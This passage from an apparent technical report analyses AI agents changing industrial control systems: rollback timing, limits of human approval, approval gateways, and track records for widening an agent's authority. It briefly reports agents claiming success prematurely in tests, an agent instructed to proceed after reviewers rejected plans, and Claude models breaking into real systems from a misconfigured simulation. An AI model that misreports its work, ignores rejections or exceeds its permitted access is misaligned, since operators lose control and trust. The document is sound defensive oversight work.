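Suppose the saved volume is 60 cubic metres. Since it was saved, water has entered at 0.05 cubic metres per second for 300 seconds, and the pump has removed 3 cubic metres. The tank now holds 60 + 15 − 3 = 72 cubic metres. A controller that reloaded the saved value would overestimate the free space by 12 cubic metres.

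Such estimates get worse with time. If the recorded inflow is 2% too low, the error is 0.3 cubic metres after 300 seconds but 3.6 after an hour. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sridhar, Ivanov and colleagues, 2022) therefore calculates how long a controller can rely on this method before the error becomes too large. It also recommends saving the states of linked subsystems at the same time. If one PLC saved its tank's level at 2:00 and the next PLC saved its own at 2:05, any water the pump moved between those times would be counted in both tanks.

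The route to the safe state also matters. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) requires a recovery plan to avoid unsafe states on the way, as well as states in which an attacker could interfere again. Simply reversing a change can fail this test. If a change moved a controller from an old level sensor to a new one, the reversal should connect the old sensor before disconnecting the new one. Otherwise, the controller briefly has no level reading.

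Even a correct recovery can start too late. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, built a tool that searches for such cases. In one of them, a water tank normally sits at level 80, the alarm sounds at 90 and the tank overflows at 100. An attacker makes the water rise unusually fast, and by the time recovery begins the level is 96. The operator correctly closes the inlet valve, which takes about 3 seconds. Meanwhile the water rises by 1.5 units a second, so it reaches

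96 + 3 × 1.5 = 100.5

and the tank overflows. The same response would have worked from any level up to 95.5. A faulty change that raised the inflow could have the same effect without any attacker.

On three test systems, 392 of the tool's 517 confirmed scenarios ended beyond recovery. That proportion is weak evidence about ordinary plants, because the tool was looking for such scenarios. More worryingly, 72% of the attacks detected by one existing detector, and 80% of those detected by another, were already past the point of recovery. Abbas and colleagues also used the tool on a working fertiliser plant, where it found a weakness of this kind that the plant's engineers confirmed.

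In 170 of the 392 scenarios, recovery was itself unsafe. In one example, a chemical reactor sends waste gas to a scrubber, which neutralises it. The normal response to overheating is to add cooling and vent gas to the scrubber, but if the reactor is already producing too much gas, venting can overload the scrubber and release toxic gas. "Go to the safe state" is therefore an incomplete instruction, because the safe state depends on the condition of the rest of the plant.

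### Will the rollback finish before the tank overflows?

Process safety time is the time between a failure and the hazardous event it causes if nothing intervenes. A rollback protects the plant only if all of its stages fit inside that time:

detection + decision + restoration + resynchronisation ≤ m × process safety time

Detection lasts from the failure until it is noticed, either by a person or automatically. Decision is the choice to roll back. Restoration puts the old configuration back in place. Resynchronisation lasts until the controller has read the plant's current state, resumed control and moved the valves to the right positions. The factor m is below 1 to provide a margin, and the examples here use one half.

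Consider a tank with 20 cubic metres of headroom, filling at 0.05 cubic metres per second. If a change to its PLC leaves the inlet valve open and the pump off, the tank overflows in

20 / 0.05 = 400 seconds

Suppose a rollback takes 390 seconds: 60 to detect the fault, 30 to decide, 240 to restore the old program and 60 to resynchronise. If every estimate were exactly right, it would finish with 10 seconds, or half a cubic metre of space, to spare. Under a rule that allows only half of the process safety time, the rollback would exceed the limit of 200 seconds.

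Even if the agent detected the fault and decided to roll back instantly, the remaining 300 seconds would still be too long. The owner has to slow the process or make more room before the change. For example, halving the inflow doubles the process safety time to 800 seconds, so the same rollback passes.

| Preparation | Process safety time | Limit at one half | Rollback time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
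| None | 400 s | 200 s | 390 s | Fails |
| Instant detection and decision | 400 s | 200 s | 300 s | Fails |
| Halve the inflow first | 800 s | 400 s | 390 s | Passes |
| Lower the water first, to leave 40 cubic metres of headroom | 800 s | 400 s | 390 s | Passes |

If V is the headroom and T the rollback time, the highest inflow that passes is

q = mV/T = 0.5 × 20 / 390 = 0.0256 cubic metres per second

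so halving the inflow to 0.025 is only just enough.

The inflow must also stay reduced during the failure. If the PLC being changed controls the inlet valve, the same fault could open the valve fully and bring the process safety time back to 400 seconds. Partly closing a separate hand valve upstream would prevent that.

Slowing the inflow can create the opposite hazard, in which the pump runs dry. Suppose the tank holds 16 cubic metres above the level at which this happens, and the fault leaves the pump running at 0.065 cubic metres per second. With the normal inflow, the pump runs dry after 16 / 0.015 = 1,067 seconds, so the 390-second rollback passes. With half the inflow, it runs dry after 16 / 0.04 = 400 seconds, and the rollback fails. The owner would have to slow the pump as well. In general, the owner should check every hazard the change could cause and use the shortest time.

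When subsystems are connected, one that recovers too slowly can make the whole system unsafe. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulates an attack on three connected subsystems. Two need 0.0116 seconds to recover, and the third needs 0.140 seconds. The third does not recover in time, and the system's average temperature falls below its safety limit.

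The time available to undo a change is counted from the failure, not from the alarm. On the Olympic pipeline, the computers recovered only after the pipe had burst. If no preparation can make the rollback fast enough, neither an agent nor an engineer can rely on it, and the change should wait for an outage unless independent protection can handle the failure.

### How rollback fails

The calculation assumes that the rollback works, and there are several common ways in which it doesn't.

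Some devices block older firmware, often because the vendor wants to stop attackers from reintroducing known flaws. Others install it but cannot read settings that the new version converted to a new format. The owner should try the downgrade on a spare device of the same model before updating the live one. If the downgrade fails, a spare that already has the old firmware and settings can serve as the rollback. A technician then has to swap the devices, so the restoration time includes the drive to the site.

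A backup may lack a trigger level that an operator adjusted last month, or it may already contain the fault. To avoid restoring a fault, Kong and colleagues hold new saved states in a buffer until the fault detector has had time to check them. If the detector needs 100 seconds of readings, a state counts as trustworthy only after 100 seconds without an alarm. The delay should match how long faults take to appear, so a plant also needs older copies of its programs from before any recent trouble. Before each change, the engineer or agent should compare the latest backup with what is actually running. Making a new backup can be difficult because a complete backup stops some controllers.

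Restoring a controller's program may not restore its place in the process. A controller that treats water in batches may keep in memory the current step, the elapsed time and the amount of chemical added. If it restarts at step 1, it may dose the same water twice. The remedy is to record these values outside the controller throughout the change, and to keep the dosing pump off after a rollback until an operator has compared the record with the tank.

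Finally, a change can cut the path needed to reverse it, as when Rogers lost access to its own routers through the network that had failed. One remedy is a second path that does not depend on the equipment being changed, such as a separate connection or a technician at the cabinet. Another is the feature that Rogers had not switched on, a timer that reverts the change unless somebody confirms it:

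1. The device stores its current configuration and starts a timer.
2. It applies the new configuration.
3. The engineer or agent reconnects, checks the result and sends a confirmation.
4. If no confirmation arrives in time, the device restores the old configuration by itself.

The timer has to run on the device, because a timer on the agent's server would be useless if the change cut the connection between them. The check should confirm that the PLC can still close its valve, not just that it answers on the network. It is also better for a separate program to run the check, since agents in the *Incident-Arena* tests often reported success too early.

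The timer replaces the detection and decision stages, so its duration goes into the same calculation. With the inflow halved, the tank allows 400 seconds. Restoration and resynchronisation take 300, which leaves at most 100 seconds for the timer. Anyone who needs longer to check the valve must first slow the inflow further. No practical timer would catch the swapped rules.

### When automatic reversion is dangerous

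A timer measures only elapsed time, so it can revert a change at a bad moment. If reloading the old program stops the PLC for a minute, the timer may trigger the reload when the tank is nearly full. If the change took a pump out of service for repair, reverting it could start the pump while a technician is working on it. Electrical isolation and a physical lock should prevent that, whatever the software does.

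Reversion can also help an attacker. If an agent installs a patch to close a hole that an intruder is using, the intruder may be able to make the device remove the patch by blocking the confirmation message. For security fixes, a missing confirmation should therefore raise an alarm and keep the device isolated, provided the process can run without the connection.

Linked devices need to revert together, even when both the old and new configurations are safe if all the devices use the same one. For example, if a change makes two PLCs exchange levels in centimetres instead of metres and only one reverts, a PLC can read a level of 2 metres as 200 metres.

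An agent that retries a change after each rollback could make the plant alternate between two configurations. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) deals with a similar problem in systems that switch between a normal and a safe controller. The safe controller takes over at one level of risk and must reduce the risk to a much lower level within a set time before the normal controller resumes. In the tank, a rollback at 90% full might have to lower the water to 60% before anyone tries the change again.

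Automatic reversion works best for changes such as a new firewall rule that can be undone without restarting anything or letting an intruder in. For a PLC, the timer should usually trigger a safe physical action first, such as closing the inlet valve through separate hardware, and call an operator. The old program can then be restored once the level is within its normal range and the linked devices are also ready to revert.

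## How much protection does human approval give?

When a rollback would finish too late, a bad change has to be stopped before it starts. Official guidance calls for a person to approve any action with serious consequences. Some reviewers will find the fault in a proposed change and others will simply click "approve", but the change record doesn't show how carefully they checked. Research on people who supervise machines, mostly in process plants and cockpits, began long before AI agents existed and gives a rough idea of what a reviewer can catch.

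### The job that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines process plants in which a computer ran the process and an operator monitored it. The owner installed the computer because it did the job better than a person, then asked a person to check that it was working properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more measurements than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

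Reviewers' limited attention also weakens the protection that approval gives. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An approval request avoids part of this problem, since it comes to the reviewer and requires an answer. But if nearly every request is harmless, reading them becomes the same kind of uneventful monitoring.

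A reviewer also has to know what the plant is doing. Operators who ran their plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Bainbridge concluded that an operator who has to take over quickly from an automatic system makes decisions with minimal information. An engineer called at 3 a.m. to approve an agent's request is in the same position.

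Skills also fade. Bainbridge argued that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on what they had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would lack that experience. After some years of letting an agent draft every edit to the control logic, an owner may find that few of the engineers could write one themselves. Those engineers would also be less likely to notice that rules 3 and 4 had changed places.

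Careful checking also takes time. In one experiment Bainbridge describes, computer assistance made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. An owner who expects thorough approval to be quick should identify which part of the engineer's work the agent removes.

### "What is it doing now?"

*Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) describes a related problem in airliners. The automation sometimes does something its operators did not expect or cannot explain. Many of these surprises involve modes. An autopilot may hold an altitude in one mode and descend in another, so a pilot who is mistaken about the mode will misjudge what the next input does. The system can also change mode by itself in response to the flight conditions or its interpretation of an earlier input.

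Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that crews seldom noticed the misunderstanding by looking at their displays. They usually noticed it when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then they might have little time to recover. With the swapped rules, this would be like learning of the edit when the pump runs dry.

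According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

- the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from a person
- the person has an incomplete understanding of how it works
- it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next

Requiring approval for each change removes the first condition, because a person instructs the agent just before it acts. The other two conditions remain, and a reviewer can still approve a change they misunderstand.

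Automation surprises are fairly common and usually harmless. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three a year. At the sample's median of 28 flights a month, that is roughly one surprise every 110 flights. About 90% did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage.

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to compare two theories of why surprises happen. The first is complacency, meaning that people trust the automation too much and stop checking it. The second is that people trying to make sense of a complicated system sometimes misunderstand it. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said it had not changed their trust in the automation, and only 9% reported a marked loss of trust. Among those who said how they discovered it,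 89% had noticed it themselves, while 7% credited a warning system and 5% the other pilot. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the second theory fitted better.

Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A survey of surprises cannot include those that nobody noticed, and complacent pilots would have more of these. The most common explanation, given in 63% of cases, was a system malfunction, which the researchers took to mean that the pilot had not understood the system. They also report that excessive trust made up only 12% of the reasons, but pilots could give several reasons each. Counted by event, 38 of the 180 surprises, or 21%, involved too much trust. About as many involved a lack of knowledge, if the 19% reported for that reason is also a share of events.

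The finding about trust may matter most to a plant's owner. Surprises seldom caused a marked loss of trust, so the owner should not count on one bad change to make reviewers much stricter. Experience does not guarantee understanding either. Researchers asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected automation behaviour. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the case, and pilots with more flying experience did no better.

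### Choosing an action and approving one

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a way to describe how much of a job a machine has taken over. It divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do more or less at each stage. When choosing an action, for example, it might list several options, act unless a person objects, or act without asking.

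Suppose the second tank in the water testbed is running low. An agent collects the level and flow readings, concludes that a sensor has failed, and drafts a program that ignores that sensor. If the agent then asks for approval, it has already done the first three stages, and a person controls only the last. An engineer who received just the readings and the diagnosis would still have to choose the remedy.

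This difference seems to affect how people cope when the machine fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues look back on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation (DOA). The more of a task the machine did, the better people and machine performed together while it worked, and the worse people performed when it broke down. They call this pattern the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

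The meta-analysis measured this with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. The degree of automation had an average correlation with performance of +0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after a breakdown. In the six experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing actions, the figures were +0.68 and −0.90. The −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure manual performance after a breakdown.

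Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that 14 of the 18 experiments used only students as participants. Of the other four, only one, with air traffic controllers, tested what happened after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a later test by the same two researchers, with licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The crews worked through realistic procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their awareness of the situation improved with more automation, and the expected drop in performance when something failed did not appear.

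In their reply, Wickens and colleagues object that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant did not close, but the software that guided the crews kept working, so it is unsurprising that more help from the software did no harm. The study measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important, and an operator can know that without knowing whether a particular valve is open. Each condition also had only eight crews, and the crews' own ratings did show the lumberjack pattern. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the effect holds in complex real work. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe et al., also tested experts in a complex control simulation, with three realistic levels of automation, and confirmed some of the laboratory results.

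A person who approves an agent's changes has to find mistakes in the work of an agent that appears to be running normally. The nuclear experiment gives some reason to think that trained crews can keep track of a plant while software guides them through a procedure, but it included no such mistakes, so it does not show that crews would notice a wrong step. The meta-analysis does not show this either, since it mostly covered people who had to take over from automation they knew had stopped.

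### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. Experienced users let the agent proceed without asking in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%, which suggests that some of them had switched from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening.

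To find out how much protection a reviewer gives, the owner needs to know what share of harmful requests the reviewer rejects. The overall approval rate doesn't measure this. If two requests in 200 are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all requests, but so does an inattentive reviewer who approves both harmful requests and rejects two harmless ones. A 93% approval rate therefore doesn't prove that the users were careless.

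An owner can measure how often reviewers catch harmful requests by mixing in some that engineers know to be harmful, with the gateway set to block them even if the reviewer approves. The result will be rough, because a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 test requests has a measured rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 36% and 81%. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the number of computer failures, because operators then stop trusting the system. The test requests should therefore be few, and reviewers should know that they exist.

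Programmers can often sensibly approve a change quickly and then watch the results, because they can usually reverse a bad edit and test the code before anybody depends on it. This habit would be risky in a plant, where a change to a PLC is already moving water while the engineer watches. The engineer's monitoring is also subject to Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention.

Pilots are in some ways a closer match for plant engineers reviewing an agent's patches, because pilots' mistakes have physical consequences. But pilots train for a particular type of aircraft, work in pairs and use automation with a fixed set of modes. An agent that writes a new fix each time gives its reviewer less opportunity to learn how it behaves. Plant engineers do usually have more time to think than pilots in flight, because most patches can wait until someone has read them properly.

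### Two hundred requests in a shift

Suppose an agent sends 200 requests during an eight-hour shift. A reviewer who does nothing else has 2.4 minutes for each. If 1% of the requests (two per shift) are harmful and the reviewer catches 60% of them, an average of 0.8 harmful changes get through each shift. With three shifts a day, that is about 17 a week.

The owner could instead send only 20 requests to the reviewer and let the agent carry out the other 180. The reviewer then has 24 minutes for each and might catch 90% of the harmful ones. Both catch rates are illustrative. The result depends on which 20 requests the reviewer sees:

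| Requests reviewed | Time for each | Harmful requests among them | Harmful changes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 2.4 minutes | 2 | 0.8 |
| 20, including both harmful ones | 24 minutes | 2 | 0.2 |
| 20 chosen at random | 24 minutes | 0.2 on average | 1.8 |

In general, if N is the number of requests, h the harmful share, s the share of harmful requests that reach the reviewer, and c the share of those that the reviewer catches, the number that get through is

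Nh(1 − sc)

Reviewing all 200 requests catches 60% of the harmful ones (sc = 1 × 0.6 = 0.6). With a 90% catch rate, reviewing the shorter list of 20 does better only if the list includes more than about two-thirds of the harmful requests (s > 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67). Extra care cannot make up for a poor selection, because even a reviewer who missed nothing on the list would need it to include 60% of the harmful requests to match reviewing all 200.

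The agent should not select which changes need human approval, because a change it has misunderstood may look routine to it. It is safer to sort requests by what they could affect, using the owner's list of permitted actions. Every edit to control logic would go to a person, even if the last fifty were fine. Rogers' upgrade shows the danger of relying on past success. Its risk algorithm lowered one phase's risk rating because the earlier phases had succeeded, and that phase failed.

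False alarms make the reviewer's job harder. If the reviewer who sees all 200 requests also rejects 5% of the 198 harmless ones, the result is 9.9 unnecessary rejections and 1.2 justified ones. Only about one rejection in nine is justified, and each of the others delays a useful repair. Colleagues will notice these delays more than the accidents the reviewer prevents, and the reviewer may become more lenient over time.

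An operator would have 2.4 minutes for every request only if requests arrived evenly. During a fault or an attack they are likely to come in bursts, and 30 requests in ten minutes leave 20 seconds for each. Woods and Sarter describe this as a general problem with automation, which takes the most effort to deal with when people are busiest. An operator who also has to run the plant, and can spare two hours of the shift for requests, has an average of 36 seconds for each of the 200.

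It is better for the agent to propose fewer changes than to combine twenty in one request, which would shorten the queue but leave the reviewer just as much to read. Most of the vulnerabilities Dragos analysed could wait or were not worth fixing, so the agent could hold many patch requests until an outage and drop others.

A reviewer who has too little time may still be blamed for a failure. Woods and Sarter heard designers defend cockpit systems by saying that the systems had "performed as designed" and that the crews had behaved erratically. After an accident at a plant, an agent's supplier could make the same argument if a person had approved every change the agent made.

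### What a useful approval contains

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes an approval process for agents that manage Kubernetes, widely used software for running cloud services across many computers. The design assumes that an attacker may have taken complete control of the agent, so all of the agent's commands pass through a gateway, which carries out harmless ones and holds those that could disrupt a live service. For each held command, a person sees who asked for the work, the agent's reason, the exact command and a preview of what it would change.

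The approval covers only that command. The gateway computes a hash, a short code derived from the command and its settings, and checks it again before execution. Any change to either produces a different hash, so an agent approved to set a level of 1.0 metres could not use that approval to set 1.1. The approval also expires, so the agent cannot save it for later.

A reviewer's approval does not override the other limits on an agent. In Podala Narasimha's example, an agent investigates errors in a payment service and proposes a restart. After an engineer approves it, Kubernetes still checks the command against its own rules. Those rules never allow an agent to delete a live service, so Kubernetes would block a deletion even if a tired engineer approved it by mistake.

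Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of the design and lists approval fatigue among the remaining risks. A hijacked agent could also write a misleading summary or propose a subtly harmful change, and Podala Narasimha accepts that only careful review protects against this.

A plant would need several additions. First, the hash has to cover the contents of any program the agent wants to load. If it covered only the command "load program 7", the agent could replace the file after the engineer approved the command.

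The preview has to include the physical process. With the swapped rules, a comparison of the old and new text would show two rules in a different order and no other difference, which looks harmless. A better preview would run both programs on the same simulated conditions and list every case in which they act differently:

*First tank nearly empty, second tank low: pump off before, pump on after.*

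Most operators would reject that. The testbed's four rules depend on only six yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the second tank is full, so a computer can try every combination (at most 2⁶ = 64). A real control program may have hundreds of conditions, and engineers would then have to choose which cases to simulate. They should choose them before they see the agent's edit.

More explanation from the agent is not necessarily useful. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that showing operators what automation was doing improved their performance when the automation controlled individual components. The benefit did not appear in a third experiment, where the automation carried out steps of a procedure by itself. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the principle to automation that works as an agent.

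The reviewer therefore needs evidence that does not come from the agent. If the agent reports that a level sensor has failed, the reviewer should be able to see the raw readings through a connection the agent cannot alter, and compare them with a second sensor or with what a colleague sees at the tank. For edits to control logic and safety limits, the reviewer could look at this evidence and write down a likely cause and remedy before opening the agent's proposal. This would keep the reviewer involved in choosing the action, which the meta-analysis suggests is worthwhile. It takes time, so it is practical for a few requests a shift but impossible for 200.

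At least one reviewer must know the plant's current state. An engineer who understands the program may not know that the standby pump is in pieces, and the operator on shift may not be able to read the code. Both should approve any change to a PLC. If either has just arrived, Bainbridge's 15 to 30 minutes is a reasonable minimum wait before they decide.

An approval can go out of date while the command stays exactly the same. In the earlier tank example, with the inflow halved to 0.025 cubic metres per second, a rollback takes 390 seconds and may use only half of the process safety time. The change is therefore safe to start only if the tank has at least

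2 × 390 × 0.025 = 19.5 cubic metres

of headroom. Suppose the operator approves it with 20 cubic metres free while the tank is filling at that rate. The spare half cubic metre is gone in 20 seconds, and the approval is no longer sound, although its hash still matches. A fixed expiry time of ten minutes would miss this. The gateway should check the headroom itself immediately before it sends the command, and ask again if there is too little.

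An agent must treat an unanswered request as a refusal. Yet the agent that made fixes in the *SHIELDS* tests had instructions to go ahead even after its reviewers had rejected three plans.

The next shift also needs to know about the change, because a fault may take hours to appear. In Bellingham, the administrator saw errors after adding his records and left without telling the controllers. A useful notice covers what changed, who approved it, which equipment might behave differently, the early signs of trouble and how to reverse the change. It should appear on the operator's screen beside the affected pump, because operators can easily read a log entry without taking it in. Any approval the agent has not used should lapse at the handover, so that the new shift can decide using its own knowledge of the plant.

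### When a person is too slow

Human approval may take longer than an attack. In Booz Allen's laboratory test, an AI model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. If an on-call engineer needs 10 minutes to wake up and log in, and another 15 to understand what the plant is doing, approval comes about 9 minutes after the attacker reaches the control zone. An owner who requires approval for every action is in effect accepting that the agent will not stop such an attack.

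Bainbridge thought that when equipment fails, a person can shut the process down if it can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

For an agent, the solution is standing authorisation with later review. Engineers decide during working hours which actions the agent may take alone, as they would with the 12 connections at the small water plant. If the agent blocks one of those connections at 3 a.m., an engineer reviews the block at 8 a.m. A person has still approved the action and had hours to think about it, but did not know the circumstances in which the agent would take it.

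Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a needless action. Suppose one alarm in ten is a real intrusion, and waiting for the engineer gives a real intruder a 50% chance of causing $1 million of damage that an immediate block would prevent. Waiting then costs an average of

0.1 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $50,000 per alarm

If the agent acts at once, nine blocks in ten are unnecessary. Acting at once is still cheaper if an unnecessary block costs less than $50,000 / 0.9, or about $56,000. A one-hour loss of remote access would usually cost less than that, but shutting down a refinery would cost more. These numbers are invented, but an owner can make the same comparison for each action on the list. Editing control logic would rarely qualify for immediate action, because a new program is seldom the fastest way to stop an intruder.

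Review after the fact cannot prevent the first mistake, so it suits only actions whose worst effect before the review is tolerable. The owner also has to limit repetition, because an agent that renews a one-hour block every hour overnight cuts the connection for longer than the engineers checked. After the first block expires, the agent should need a person's approval to block the same connection again.

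The morning reviewer also knows how the night turned out, which makes the agent's decision harder to judge. Woods and Sarter describe how outsiders who know the outcome find it hard to see why a crew missed the warning signs. A reviewer can just as easily make the opposite error and think the agent was right to block a connection because nothing happened, even though its reason was bad. The reviewer should therefore decide whether the block was justified using only the readings the agent had at the time, before seeing what the plant did afterwards.

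## What evidence should widen or withdraw an agent's authority?

Every morning review adds an entry to the agent's record. Whether a few months without incidents justify less supervision depends on what the agent was doing in those months and how many chances it had to fail.

### Four stages of authority

An owner can widen an agent's authority one stage at a time.

| Stage | What the owner measures | What a pass shows |
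|---|---|---|
| Watching: the agent records what it would have done | How often engineers prefer its choice to the one they made, and how many of its choices would have done harm | It chooses sensibly on this plant's ordinary faults |
| Advising: engineers see its recommendations | Errors in the recommendations, and how many of them engineers catch | The advice is worth reading, and the readers are checking it |
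| Executing approved changes | Whether it ran exactly the approved command, and whether its report matches an independent log | It carries out instructions faithfully |
| Standing authorisation for one class of change at one site | Harmful actions, needless actions and requests that the gateway refused | It handles that class acceptably in the conditions the site has met so far |

Letting an agent watch the plant is safe and takes little setup, because the agent needs only a read-only connection. But the engineer still decides what happens. If the agent would have closed the inlet valve and the engineer started the pump instead, all later readings show the effects of starting the pump. The owner can therefore score only the first disagreement between the agent and the engineer in each incident. Engineers should do the scoring without knowing which choice was the agent's.

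While an agent only advises or executes approved changes, the plant may have a clean record because engineers catch the agent's errors. Suppose the agent makes 200 recommendations, 10 of them harmful, and the engineers reject all 10. Nothing goes wrong at the plant, even though the agent was wrong 5% of the time. A standing authorisation removes this review, so before granting one, the owner needs to know how often the agent's unreviewed recommendations are wrong.

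### How little a clean record proves

Suppose each change has the same chance p of failing, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance of n clean changes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Any failure rate below the bound is still compatible with the record.

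| Clean changes in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 50 changes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 weeks |
| 50 | 6% | 1 year |
| 300 | 1% | 6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 years |

(For small n the approximation is a little high, so the first two rows use the exact formula.)

In the earlier patching example, patching the running plant cost less than isolating the controller only if the agent kept the chance of a trip below 1.5%. Showing that would take about 200 patches without a trip, or four years. In the example of an agent with unlimited authority, the break-even point was one bad change in 3,200. At the assumed 200 changes a year, the owner would need 48 years without a failure to show that the agent met that threshold.

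The 1% figure is an upper bound, so an agent with 300 clean changes may have a true failure rate far below it. Even an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 changes.

The calculation is also valid only if all the changes are alike. If 290 of the 300 were firewall blocks and 10 were firmware updates, the bound for firmware is 26%. Rogers made the mistake of treating the phases of its upgrade as alike. An owner has to count each class of change separately, and the rare, difficult classes will have the shortest records.

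It is also hard to say when a change counts as clean. For example, the edit that swaps rules 3 and 4 should not count until the first tank has run low while the second needs water. Engineers may have to create that condition during an outage.

The owner can measure near misses without waiting for an accident. If the gateway refused 6 of the agent's 300 requests, engineers can study six mistakes that did no harm. The 41 valve closures on the Olympic pipeline could have served the same purpose if anyone had compared their peak pressures with what the pipe could withstand.

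### Sixty sites are not sixty experiments

Pooling records across sites shortens the 60 years only to the extent that failures at different sites are independent. If 60 sites each make 50 changes a year, they reach 3,000 in one year. But if they all install the same 50 patches with the same AI model, and a bad patch fails everywhere, the 3,000 installations contain only 50 independent trials, and the bound is 6%.

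Real sites fall somewhere between these extremes. A rough correction is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of sites that install each patch and ρ is the correlation between the results at any two of them. With 60 sites and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 installations are worth about 435, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.7%.

Sites in one region also share their weather. Suppose the model handles low water badly, and a drought severe enough to expose the flaw comes once in ten years. There is a 90% chance that the year of pooled records includes no such drought. All 60 sites would then have clean records, even though a later drought could make them all fail in the same week.

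Pooling is more useful for reporting failures, because a failure at one site can serve as a warning to the other 59. But grid utilities have no easy official route to joint trials. NERC's *New Technology Enablement and Field Testing* (2024) explains that a utility can seek approval for a field test only after NERC has approved a request to write or revise a standard. The utility must therefore know which gap in the standards it is investigating before the test begins. The white paper proposes regional trials of new technology, including AI, outside that process, but only as a concept.

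### Test copies and digital twins

A digital twin is a software model of a particular plant that engineers keep updated with the plant's readings. With a test bench that has the same PLCs, it can reproduce the control program, the network messages and normal water flow. It will usually miss anything nobody recorded, such as a worn valve, a sticking sensor or a link like the one between the office computer and the control system at the Hatch nuclear plant.

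Agents have performed both better and worse in more realistic tests than in simulation. The KTH agent performed worse on a replica network than in its training simulation. In Bindschaedler's tests on cloud services, agents limited to seven actions did less harm live than in simulation, but agents with ordinary command-line tools did more harm live. None of these tests involved a physical plant.

An owner can measure part of the gap by feeding last month's commands into the twin and comparing its predicted levels with the recorded ones. In the small tank used earlier to illustrate Simplex, the inlet valve took 10 seconds to close and the trigger level needed a margin of 5.5 centimetres. If the real valve takes 14 seconds, the margin has to be 7.5 centimetres, and a trigger level 2 centimetres too high would pass in a twin still set to 10 seconds. Replaying the old commands would reveal the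 slow valve, but not how the plant behaves in conditions it did not meet last month.

A digital twin is most useful for rejecting bad changes. Ten thousand clean runs on it do not add ten thousand to the sample size, n, because the owner needs to know how often changes that pass on the twin fail in the plant, and can measure that only from changes made in the plant.

The copy also has to be separate from the plant. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four exercises in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the exercises connected to the internet, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. The equivalent at a plant would be an engineering workstation that can reach both the copy and the live controllers.

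### When the model changes

A supplier can replace the model inside an agent without changing anything the plant's staff can see. The existing evidence about the agent's judgement then describes the previous model.

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Claude Mythos 5.1 was nominally a small update, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, describes a new round of testing, with mixed results on its standard safety tests compared with Mythos 5. Ten weeks later METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a summary of its tests on the next version, Mythos 5.2, which it considered a substantial step up on tasks whose results people can verify. A plant that makes 50 changes a year would have made about ten in those ten weeks. Even if none failed, that would be enough to show only that the failure rate was below 26%.

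Some evidence remains valid after a model update because it doesn't depend on the model. The gateway still blocks the same commands, rollback takes as long as before, and the engineers' analysis of the worst combination of permitted commands still holds. This is a strong reason to base authority on enforced limits and use the agent's record as a supplement.

The owner needs a contract that forbids unannounced updates to the agent and keeps the old version available. Engineers can then run the new version on stored readings from past incidents and examine every case in which it chooses differently from the old one. Agreement shows only that the two versions behave alike on familiar problems, so the new one should also run on live plant data for some time before it is allowed to act.

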